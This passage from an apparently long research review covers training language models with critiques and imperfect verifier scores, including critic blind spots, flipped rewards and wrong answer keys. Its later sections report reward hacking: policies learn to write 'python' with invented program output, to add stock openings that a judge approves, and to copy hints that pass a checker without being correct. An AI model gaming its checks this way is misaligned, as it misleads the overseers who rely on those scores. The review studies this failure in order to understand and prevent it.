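Hiding the information from the critic lowered performance by 7.5 points on average. For the two Gemma models, training on the uninformed critic's critiques and corrections worked less well than training on the informed critic's corrected actions alone, but still better than no training.

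Unlike the controlled test of Critique-Guided Distillation, this experiment let the critic's mistakes reach the targets. But it can't show how much damage false critiques did, because the uninformed critic also flagged different steps and proposed different corrections, and the paper does not report how often it was wrong. Some of the loss may have come from bad corrections that would have done the same harm without any critique. The policy could also have learned less from critiques that were accurate but vaguer.

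### Taking on a critic's blind spots and habits

If a critic regularly misses one kind of mistake, training on its critiques will tend to remove the other kinds and leave that one. A further test by Zeng and colleagues may show this happening. They let the informed critic replace any action it judged wrong while the agent worked, and compared agents before and after training. These are the WebShop results:

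| Model | Corrections per attempt, before → after | Success with corrections, before → after | Success without corrections, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.77 → 3.73 | 80% → 72% | 43.1% → 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.25 → 2.82 | 80% → 68% | 42.1% → 62.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 5.99 → 2.66 | 81% → 75% | 24.3% → 58.9% |

The trained agents did much better than the untrained ones when working without the critic, and the critic found less to correct in their work. But when both had the critic's help, the trained agents succeeded less often. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to avoid the errors the critic catches, while the errors it misses had become more damaging. The critic's instructions for WebShop were to block specific errors and approve a step when unsure, so it would have let many other mistakes through.

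A less worrying explanation is that the critic was responsible for some of the untrained agents' success with corrections. An untrained agent makes more obvious mistakes, so the critic takes over more of its actions, and the critic can see which product the agent is supposed to buy. On τ²-Bench, training raised success with corrections for all three models, so the pattern does not hold on every benchmark.

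A critic and an agent share the most blind spots when they are the same model. In some runs, Gemma 4 31B was both agent and critic, and only the critic had the privileged information. One round of training raised its success rate on τ²-Bench from 65.1% to 69.4%, but a second round lowered it to 65.4%. On WebShop, the second round helped slightly. The τ²-Bench evaluation has only 60 tasks, so the decline could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test whether shared blind spots caused it.

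Bai and colleagues saw a clearer case of a model developing an unwanted habit, though not from critiques. After training a model on revisions, they trained it further by reinforcement learning, using a preference model that had learned harmlessness from an AI's choices between pairs of answers. With too much of this training, the policy became overly harsh and added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. The policy learned from repeated bias in scores, so this case doesn't show whether written critiques with the same bias would have done more or less harm.

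## Reinforcement learning and self-distillation with critiques of varied quality

In reinforcement learning and self-distillation, the policy keeps generating new attempts and the critic keeps critiquing them, whereas a supervised training set stays fixed. Some of these methods test the revised answer before using it to update the policy, and others update the policy without testing it.

Some experiments cut critiques down to a bare verdict, others use weaker critics, and others supply accurate text that doesn't follow the policy's own reasoning. None of the studies below mixed in false critiques at a known rate, so they provide more evidence about vague, missing and badly matched critiques than about hallucinated flaws.

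### Scoring the revision

The obvious way to train with critiques is to reward both the first attempt and the revision. Song and colleagues found that this made revisions better but hardly improved first attempts, which are what users see when nobody supplies a critique. The policy can earn more reward just by getting better at revising. It could even learn to ignore the critiques, because the reward would still be well defined if the critiques were meaningless text.

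The paper's own method, which learns from the revision as if it were a first answer, outperformed training on scores alone in logic puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. So did training the policy to predict the critiques. The method did less well when the feedback was only "correct" or "incorrect". Such feedback leaves out the diagnosis but contains nothing false, so the weaker results measure the effect of missing information.

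Song and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only correct revisions. This keeps the training data free of code broken by bad critiques, but it did worse than methods that also make failed revisions less likely. They did not separate failures caused by bad critiques from other failures, so the result doesn't show whether those caused by bad critiques were useful to learn from.

### Three levels of detail

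Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared critiques that differed in how much they told the policy. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on scores alone until it stopped improving. It still failed 29% of the training questions on all four attempts. They then asked it to revise those failed answers after one of three critiques:

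- a bare verdict that the solution was incorrect;
- the same verdict with the correct final answer;
- a step-by-step critique written by a model, ending in a verdict.

The bare verdict led to a correct revision on 7.1% of the questions, and adding the final answer did not help (6.9%). Step-by-step critiques led to a correct revision on 55.4%. The paper classes only 60% of these critiques as valid, and its figures don't show how the other 40% affected the revisions.

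Their training method, Critique-GRPO, asks for revisions only when every first attempt at a question has failed. It adds a few of the revisions to the group of attempts, choosing correct ones first, and then makes the better answers in the group more likely. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Bare verdicts | 44.6% | 66.0% |
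| Verdicts with the final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

For both models, bare verdicts produced a little over 40% of the improvement that step-by-step critiques did. A bare verdict adds no information to the score, so this part of the gain must come from the extra attempts and how the method learns from them. The rest of the gain, about two and a half points for Qwen2.5-7B, depended on the critique's content.

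Adding the method's parts one at a time supports this reading. With step-by-step critiques, including one random revision in each group raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.6 points. Choosing correct revisions first added 0.7, and giving more weight to tokens to which the current policy assigns low probability added 3.1. A critique can lead the policy to a solution it would rarely produce on its own, but the training rule determines how much the policy learns from that solution.

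Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect detailed critiques to help. Suppose a solution has six steps and each step has ten options. A policy that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try up to 10⁶ combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the policy can fix the steps in order in at most 6 × 10 = 60 tries. The argument assumes that the critique identifies the right step. A critique that blamed an earlier, correct step would make the policy look for alternatives to it.

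### Who scores the revision?

An outcome check protects against a bad critique only if it is independent of the critic. In Critique-GRPO, that independence depends on the type of critique. For bare verdicts, a program compares the answer with an answer key. The paper also describes a version for step-by-step critiques in which the critic's verdict becomes the score, and the same system scores the revisions. A critic that wrongly judges that `range(len(numbers))` runs past the end of the list could then reject a correct loop, suggest `range(len(numbers) - 1)`, and approve the broken result.

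A critique that reveals the answer can also make it easier for a model to pass an independent check without good reasoning. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* tested Critique-GRPO on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with updates based on an outcome score. Each critique ended with the correct final answer. The 1.7B model averaged 34.1% on six maths benchmarks before training, 45.4% after training on scores alone, and 31.9% after Critique-GRPO. The 0.6B model also scored lower after Critique-GRPO than before training.

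One possible explanation is that the policy copied the answer from the critique onto a faulty derivation. The outcome check would pass such a revision, and the policy would learn to state answers it hadn't worked out. The paper did not test this explanation for Critique-GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also included the final answer in some of their runs and still saw gains, so the harm may depend on the model or implementation details.

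### Weaker critics and self-written critiques

The most direct comparison of better and worse critics comes from *MulFeRL*, which trained one policy with four methods and four critics. Its own method works like this:

1. The policy writes eight attempts at a question, and a checker scores them.
2. If some pass and some fail, the policy learns from the difference, with no critique.
3. If all eight fail, a critic writes a joint critique of the group, with the main issue and the steps to fix it. The policy tries eight more times with this critique in view.
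4. If some of the new attempts pass, the policy learns from the difference between them. If all of them pass, it learns from the contrast with the earlier failures.
5. If all eight fail again, the critic gets one more chance. If that fails too, the policy learns nothing from the question.

A critique that doesn't help wastes computation but doesn't change the weights. The critic sees only groups in which every attempt has failed, so it can't turn a right answer into a wrong one by hallucinating a flaw unless the checker has wrongly rejected a right answer. If a critique misleads most of the eight new attempts but a few ignore it and pass, the update favours those few. Because the critique is in the policy's prompt during these updates, the policy could learn to rely less on bad critiques, although the experiments didn't measure this.

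The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores on eight benchmarks. SDPO is Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method, and the next column shows results for Song and colleagues' method of learning to predict critiques.

| Critic | SDPO | Predicting critiques | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (the policy before training) | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
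| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

Training on scores alone raised the policy from 50.3% to 61.2%. SDPO, Critique-GRPO and predicting critiques all ended about three points below that when they used the weakest critic, so poor critiques were worse than none, although the policy still improved well beyond its untrained score.

With the weakest critic, MulFeRL matched score-only training, but it fell 7 points from its GPT-4o result, the largest drop of the four methods. This would be expected if the checker prevents bad critiques from doing harm but can't supply the good critiques they replaced. The result doesn't prove this, because the four methods differ in many other ways and the researchers were comparing their own method with competitors.

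The paper does not report how often each critic was wrong. A 1.7B model probably hallucinates more flaws than GPT-4o, misses more real ones, and gives vaguer advice. The table therefore can't separate the effect of false claims from the effects of the other two weaknesses.

In the second row, the policy learns from critiques written by an earlier version of itself. With MulFeRL, these critiques kept about 60% of the advantage that GPT-4o's critiques had over score-only training, but with Critique-GRPO they kept almost none.

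Zhang and colleagues had reported a much better result for Critique-GRPO. Their Qwen3-8B averaged 68.13% with self-written critiques and 68.26% with GPT-4o's. Qwen3-8B is a larger model that reasons at length before answering, so it may be a better critic of its own work than Qwen3-4B. The size of an external critic also mattered little in their tests. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% with critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to write them, compared with 47.1% with GPT-4o's critiques and 46.8% with those from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

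The paper's abstract overstates the gain from self-written critiques. It reports a 16.7-point improvement over score-only training on AIME 2024, but the results table shows 60% with critiques and 50% with scores alone. On the 30-problem test, that is a gain of three problems rather than the five implied by the abstract.

### Raw error messages and reflections

In SDPO, the policy learns directly from the predictions of a copy of itself with the feedback in its prompt, so there is no revision for an outcome check to score. If the policy makes several attempts at a question and one succeeds, SDPO also adds the successful attempt to the copy's prompt, where it can be more useful than the feedback. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, tested how much SDPO depends on these successes by allowing one attempt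 per question, which left the copy with only the feedback. On FINER, a task in which the model labels items in financial filings, SDPO did much worse with one attempt than with eight.

"Worse" here means worse than SDPO with eight attempts. Raw feedback did not push the model below its starting point. In the main experiments, which also allowed one attempt per question, it mostly just failed to help. The table shows the share of problems solved completely:

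| Task | Untrained | SDPO with raw feedback | With reflections and stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria (programs that search a tape for a pattern) | 0.4% | 1.0% | 35.8% |
| BouncingSim, easy (simulating bouncing objects) | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| BouncingSim, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| FINER | 39.3% | 40.9% | 53.7% |

The raw feedback came from running the programs or checking the answers, so it was accurate but vague. An error message shows that a program failed on some input but rarely shows which decision caused the failure. The last column adds a step in which the policy writes a reflection on each failure, explaining the likely cause and the fix. The policy also keeps a list of lessons from earlier failures, called a playbook, and a store of past solutions.

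Each part of the method improved results on Manufactoria. The full method passed 77% of test cases on average, compared with 51% without reflections and about 60% without either the playbook or the stored solutions. SDPO with raw feedback passed 38%. So explaining an accurate error message made it much more useful, even though the model that made the error also wrote the explanation.

Self-written reflections can be wrong, and the paper doesn't measure how often they are. In one of its examples, an imprecise lesson caused a new bug. The task was to accept any tape that contains the pattern BRBR. The policy's program wrongly rejected GBRBR because the tape starts with G. The reflection correctly diagnosed this, and the playbook gained a rule to skip symbols outside the pattern. The next program applied the rule too broadly and looped forever when the tape ran out. A second reflection restricted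 the rule to tapes with symbols left, and the next program passed every test.

In this case, running the program exposed the problem. An essay can't be tested this way, so an overbroad lesson from a critique of one could stay in the playbook. The method partly guards against this by having the policy label the existing lessons as helpful, harmful or neutral after each failure, then deleting those with at least as many harmful labels as helpful ones. But a false lesson may remain if the policy also treats the false claim as true when it assigns the labels.

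The benefit didn't always last. On the easy version of BouncingSim, performance began to decline after about 60 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest using reflections early, when successes are rare, and then switching to training on scores.

### Learning a rule that contradicts what the model knows

A false critique often conflicts with something the model already does correctly. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) is relevant because two of its five tasks used rules that contradict the model's habits. In one, the correct answers to arithmetic problems were in base nine, but the problems did not specify the base. The teacher saw a full worked answer, and the policy had to learn the rule from the teacher's predictions.

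Across more than 1,200 training runs, the policy learned such contradictory rules much better when the teacher wrote the training attempts than when the policy wrote them itself. Who wrote the attempts mattered less on ordinary tasks. SDPO trains on the policy's own attempts, so the policy may learn a false claim more slowly when it conflicts with a strong habit than when it concerns something the policy is unsure of. This is an inference, because every worked answer in these experiments was correct under the task's rule.

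The runs also differed in how quickly the teacher's weights followed the policy's. Faster following improved learning up to a point that depended on the task, then made it worse. In theory, a teacher that changes with the policy can reinforce a repeated false claim, so the speed that works best with accurate feedback may not be the safest when a critic consistently makes the same errors. The experiments did not test this.

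### Accurate text that discourages correct steps

Self-distillation can penalise a correct answer even when everything in the teacher's prompt is true. Kara and Ersoy (2026) showed this in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* by changing only the text given to the teacher. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was a fixed copy of it. The teacher was given a reference solution in one condition and, in the other, feedback that followed the policy's own attempt step by step. The feedback came from a larger model, QwQ-32B.

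This feedback is closer to a corrected solution than to an ordinary critique. The critic, which has access to the reference solution, copies the correct steps, replaces the first wrong step with a right one, and continues in the policy's notation to the final answer. Both conditions were therefore meant to supply correct information, so the experiment compares aligned feedback with misaligned text rather than true critiques with false ones.

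| Training | Answers right | Questions right by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned feedback | 35.8% | 56.7% |

Training with step-aligned feedback beat training with scores alone by 16.11 points and training with the reference solution by 5.27 points. But the test had only 30 problems with 12 answers each, so the second gap amounts to 19 answers out of 360. Kara and Ersoy also used the same test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each method and each measure. At the end of training, both kinds of self-distillation led score-only training by only about 8 points. The researchers chose problems that the untrained policy usually failed because self-distillation can help most on those.

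Plots of individual attempts show why alignment might matter. For one fully correct attempt, the reference solution made the teacher's predictions differ from the policy's at almost every token. The reference reached the same answer by another route, so the update would have discouraged correct steps because of their wording. With step-aligned feedback, the teacher agreed with the correct attempt throughout. For an attempt with one error, it disagreed mostly after the wrong step.

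Two other examples have awkward implications for people who write critiques:

- When the feedback merely said that the steps were correct, without copying them, the teacher again discouraged tokens across a correct attempt.
- When the feedback quoted a wrong step in full and then corrected it, the teacher encouraged the wrong step.

So a critique could correctly report that `return total / len(numbers)` crashes on an empty list but, by quoting that line, make it more likely. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the cause is a copying mechanism in language models, which makes text from earlier in the prompt more likely to appear again. This could also explain why the agents in *Feedback That Backfires* repeated failed tool calls that they could see in their prompts. The evidence for these two effects consists of plots of single attempts, so it doesn't show how much such critiques would harm a trained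 policy.

### A teacher that recognises errors but continues them

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* proposes CriticOPD to address a related problem in on-policy distillation, where the policy generates its own attempts and a stronger teacher model assigns a probability to each token. The teacher doesn't need to be a copy of the policy. If the policy has already made a mistake, the teacher may treat it as correct and predict what would follow from it.

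The researchers measured this with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They took 85 wrong solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve, cut each solution at several points, and had the teacher finish it. From the start, the teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time. From the last cut, it reached the right answer only 29% of the time and the policy's wrong answer 35% of the time. When the policy's solution was correct, the teacher continued it to the right answer at least 93% of the time, so length alone did not cause the decline.

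Yet the same teacher could still point out errors. Between 73 and 81% of its flags were valid, and this share was about the same whether it could rarely or usually finish the solution correctly. The judge model also counted a flag as valid if the flagged step only repeated an earlier mistake or followed from one, so some valid flags did not identify the original error.

CriticOPD uses this ability as follows:

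1. The policy writes a solution, and an answer key checks the result.
2. If the solution is wrong or unfinished, the teacher reads it along with the correct answer and lists the errors. Each entry quotes a sentence and suggests a fix.
3. A program keeps the solution up to the end of the last paragraph with a listed error and discards the rest.
4. The policy reads the critique and the correct answer, then writes a new ending.
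5. The teacher scores every token of the new ending with the critique in view. The policy learns from those scores without seeing the critique.

The answer key determines which solutions receive a critique, but nothing checks the new ending before the policy learns from it. If a hallucinated flaw leads the policy to a wrong conclusion and also misleads the teacher, the update can reinforce that conclusion. The correct answer in the prompt limits this risk.

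A true critique strongly affects the teacher's scores. At 132 cut points, the researchers compared a passage that corrected the policy's error with one that continued it. The teacher scored the correction higher by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it. The same mechanism could presumably lead the teacher to favour a false correction, but the researchers did not test one.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.65% on six maths benchmarks after training with CriticOPD, compared with 50.08% after ordinary on-policy distillation. Its answers became about twice as long, and it did worse than the ordinary version when the token limit was 8,000 or less. The model had partly learned to reason for longer, but it also got better at recovering from errors, scoring about 4 points higher than the ordinary version when continuing from late in a wrong solution.

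### How much the words of the critique mattered

The researchers then changed what the policy and teacher read, with one training run for each version:

| Text in the prompt | Average score | Change from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% | |
| Critique only | 53.72% | −0.85 |
| Generic request to redo the work | 53.11% | −1.46 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67% | −5.90 |
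| No rewriting (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 50.18% | −4.39 |

The drop of 5.90 points comes from a version that removed the critique but still gave the policy the correct answer. That version did worse than no rewriting at all. The researchers think the policy learned to state the given answer without correcting the derivation. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of the critique and the harm from showing an answer without an explanation, so it does not prove that the critique is essential.

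The generic request is a cleaner replacement. It read, "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." When this text replaced both the critique and the answer, the method kept two thirds of its advantage over ordinary distillation. It scored only 0.61 points lower than the version that had a critique but no answer. Repeated runs of the same method typically varied by up to about half a point, so this difference could be mostly chance.

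The gap looked larger when averaged over three runs, with the generic version scoring 52.87%, 1.78 points below the full method. Answers from the two versions were about equally long, so length does not explain this gap. But the full method included the correct answer as well as the critique, and the paper has no three-run average for the critique alone. The best estimate is therefore that the critique's wording added between half a point and two points.

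The generic version probably still used part of the critic's diagnosis, so its results don't show that the diagnosis hardly matters. According to the paper's appendix, every version used the same critic, and the generic one replaced only the feedback text. This implies that the critic's last flagged error still determined where the policy began to rewrite, though the paper doesn't say so. If so, the policy still received some information about the error's location without the explanation. A hallucinated flaw could then move the starting point even though the policy never read about it.

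Another test suggests that the starting point matters. When the feedback covered only the first listed error and the policy rewrote from there, the average was 51.56%, lower than the 53.11% for the generic request, which described no errors. The average was 53.31% with the first three errors and 53.72% with all of them. Each step gave the policy more text and also moved the starting point later, so the separate effects aren't clear. Testing the generic request with a randomly chosen starting point would help separate them.

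This test also roughly measures the harm from missed flaws. Limiting critiques to 512 tokens cut off 79% of them, and the program discarded any incomplete entry. The average fell to 51.72%, two points lower than with the normal limit of 2,048 tokens. Incomplete critiques therefore lowered the average more than the generic request did, again perhaps because they moved the starting point.

The small gap between specific and generic feedback also doesn't show that false claims are harmless. Some of the listed errors were probably not real, so the gap is the benefit of the valid claims minus any harm from the false ones. A hypothetical 1-point gap could mean that the valid claims added 1 point and the false ones had no effect, or that the valid claims added 2 points and the false ones took away 1. Removing the false claims from the same critiques and training again from the same starting points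 would distinguish the two cases.

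## Training with wrong scores, and how the two kinds of error compare

None of the critique-training experiments fixed the share of false claims in advance. Setting an error rate is easier with scores, because a program can flip a 1 to a 0, whereas someone has to write a false critique. Researchers who study scores take a checker they trust, make it wrong at a chosen rate, and train a policy on the scores it gives.

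### Scores flipped at set rates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems and GRPO with eight attempts per problem, and took the results of a full test suite as the true scores. They then flipped some of the scores at random, with one rate for correct programs and another for incorrect ones. After 1,410 training steps, they measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

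| False accepts | False rejects | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

J is the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong answers pass. As the theory predicts, the policy improved when J was positive and hardly changed when J was zero. When J was −0.1, the policy ended up solving about one problem in 594.

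The theory also predicts that random errors slow learning without lowering the final accuracy, but these runs can't confirm that. They all stopped after the same number of steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, and the researchers take no position on what accuracy the runs would have reached with more training.

In other experiments, the damage ranged from almost none to severe. In the best-known favourable result, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when no scores were reversed. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) flipped scores at random and saw losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. They had trained without clipping, a standard limit on how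 far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

The effect of wrong scores also depends on whether the program flips them in whole groups or individually. Gupta and Joshi's *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing the scores of whole groups of attempts at rates up to 15% kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A plausible reason is that a group of eight right answers gives the policy no training signal if all eight pass or all eight fail. If only one fails by mistake, GRPO scores it below the other seven and pushes the policy away from it. With 10% individual flips, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flipped score.

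### Do false accepts do more harm than false rejects?

Rad and colleagues report two runs with the same J of 0.3. The run with only false rejects scored 1.4 points higher than the run with only false accepts, a difference of about eight problems. The published table does not include the spread between runs.

Rad and colleagues say that this supports their theoretical convergence rates, but those rates seem to predict the opposite. Late in training, errors should disappear faster when there are no false rejects, which favours the run with only false accepts. The result fits the early part of training better. The policy started out solving about one problem in eight, and false accepts weaken the signal most when right answers are rare. Using the formula of Rad and colleagues for large groups, 70% false accepts would leave 23% of the clean training signal at that point, and 70% false rejects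 would leave 52%. (This treats all the problems as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide.)

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* includes a larger grid of 25 combinations, with five rates of each error. It measures the highest average test reward that the policy reached at any point, which was 0.892 with 5% of each error and 0.781 with 50% of each. Ten pairs of runs in the grid swap the two rates, such as 30% false rejects with 40% false accepts and the reverse. The run with more false rejects did better in six pairs, worse in three, and the same in one.

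That is weak evidence of a preference. Nearly every entry comes from a single seed, and the largest gap within a pair is 0.026. At the lowest rate of false rejects, raising false accepts from 5% to 15% appeared to *increase* the peak by 0.014, so differences of that size may be chance. The paper says that the swaps do not establish a general preference between precision and recall. Gupta and Joshi nonetheless list the paper among those that advise putting precision first, and they consider the conflict between that advice and Rad and colleagues' recommendation to look at J unresolved.

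Tests with real checkers compare the two kinds of error more clearly, though the checkers also differ in other ways. Cai and colleagues trained four models on maths problems, using scores from either a rule-based checker, which mostly errs by rejecting right answers, or a language model judge, which more often errs by accepting wrong ones. In the third condition, called appeals, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. The last condition used these appeals for the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

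| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The judge's scores led to worse policies than the rule's scores for every model, and they left Llama below its starting point. Random errors don't explain this, because the judge's J on MATH-500 was about 0.5, and random errors at that level would only have slowed learning. The policy may instead have found kinds of wrong answer that the judge reliably accepts.

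Appeals on their own lowered the average for three of the four models, even though they restore right answers that had been rejected. The small model that reviews the appeals also accepts some wrong answers, which turns correct rejections into false accepts. Xu and colleagues, in a study that Gupta and Joshi review, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points from the same kind of recheck. They did not report how often their rechecking model accepted wrong answers, so it's hard to say why the two studies differ.

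### Random rewards and wrong answer keys

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a policy could improve even when its scores had nothing to do with its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. If this held in general, there would be little reason to worry about a checker's errors.

It did not hold for other families of models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition set after the model's release. Researchers have offered three explanations:

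- Clipping may favour answers that the model already finds likely. Qwen's habit of reasoning in code happens to work well on these problems, so training that merely strengthens the habit raises the score.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
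- Strong models may benefit whatever their family. A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter and found gains on some models other than Qwen.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Under all three explanations, the improvement comes from abilities the model already had, so none suggests that random scores teach anything new.

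Shao and colleagues also trained on an answer key meant to contain only wrong answers and came within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 answers from that key and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another format. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the acceptable answers to each problem, removed the 16.4% of entries that were right, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

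With every answer in the key now wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Training with a key of random numbers was much worse and left the model less accurate than it was before training.

A wrong key causes both kinds of error. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts any attempt that makes the same mistake as the key. The mistakes in this key came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the policy could match them easily, and it earned an average reward 149% higher than on the clean data. The result doesn't contradict the experiments with random flips, because Lv and colleagues reversed scores regardless of which mistakes the model tended to make, while this key rewarded those mistakes.

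The damage grew with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, none of the improved training algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried did better than ordinary GRPO. One of these was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi add that it failed even with the true error rates. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, which isn't the case here.

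Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) contained errors. One researcher corrected each task and another checked the correction. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

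Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the most careful comparison of error types in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then made the checker err in specific, consistent ways.

Systematic false rejects did surprisingly little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common equation format, the models stopped using that format and kept learning. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost nothing passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Learning took longer, but in both cases it recovered.

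False accepts were more dangerous than false rejects. One checker passed any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 nearly every attempt passed, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from, and the policy stopped improving. It did not get worse, since correct answers still passed too.

Another checker passed every answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it, kept reasoning properly, and levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the policy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The word itself was harmless, but the policy had learned to use it in answers that didn't work, writing something resembling a program and following it with an invented output.

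Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger:

C(t) = (1/n) × sum of the true advantages of the n answers that contain trigger t

For example, suppose half the attempts in every group are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 10 answers contain the trigger and 3 are right, C is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive C usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C mostly did no harm, because the policy stopped using them before they could be rewarded much.

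The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, allowing only those slightly too high or only those slightly too low. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted both, but it produced a worse policy, probably because it steadily pushed answers in one direction.

A policy may also do badly when errors depend only partly on the answer. Cai and colleagues set false accepts at 20% and false rejects at either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was positive for both formats, but training without a correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, a surprisingly large effect for methods that assume constant error rates. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's usual standardisation of scores,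 so a run that skipped it without correcting anything would help explain the difference.

Moya and colleagues tested their theory of false accepts on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence by following rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint always passed. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

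They then added audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was really correct, and used them to push the policy away from accepted errors. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the policy's answers were correct, and when they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, because the model had practised copying the hint as often as answering correctly before GRPO began. The audits were also never wrong. In a simpler simulation, correctness fell throughout when errors made up half of the accepted answers at the start, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%.

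Real checkers show both patterns. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that would approve stock openings, and a policy trained on its scores came to answer with the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. They also describe a set of incomplete unit tests that raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. The share of wrong programs that passed those tests did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

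The general problem is older than automatic checkers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to Moya and colleagues' summary of the result, the harder a policy optimises an imperfect reward, the more the intended reward can suffer.

### Wrong scores and wrong critiques side by side

The table compares the reported results for the two kinds of error. "Untested" means none of the experiments described so far measured the effect.

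| | Wrong scores | Wrong critiques |
|---|---|---|
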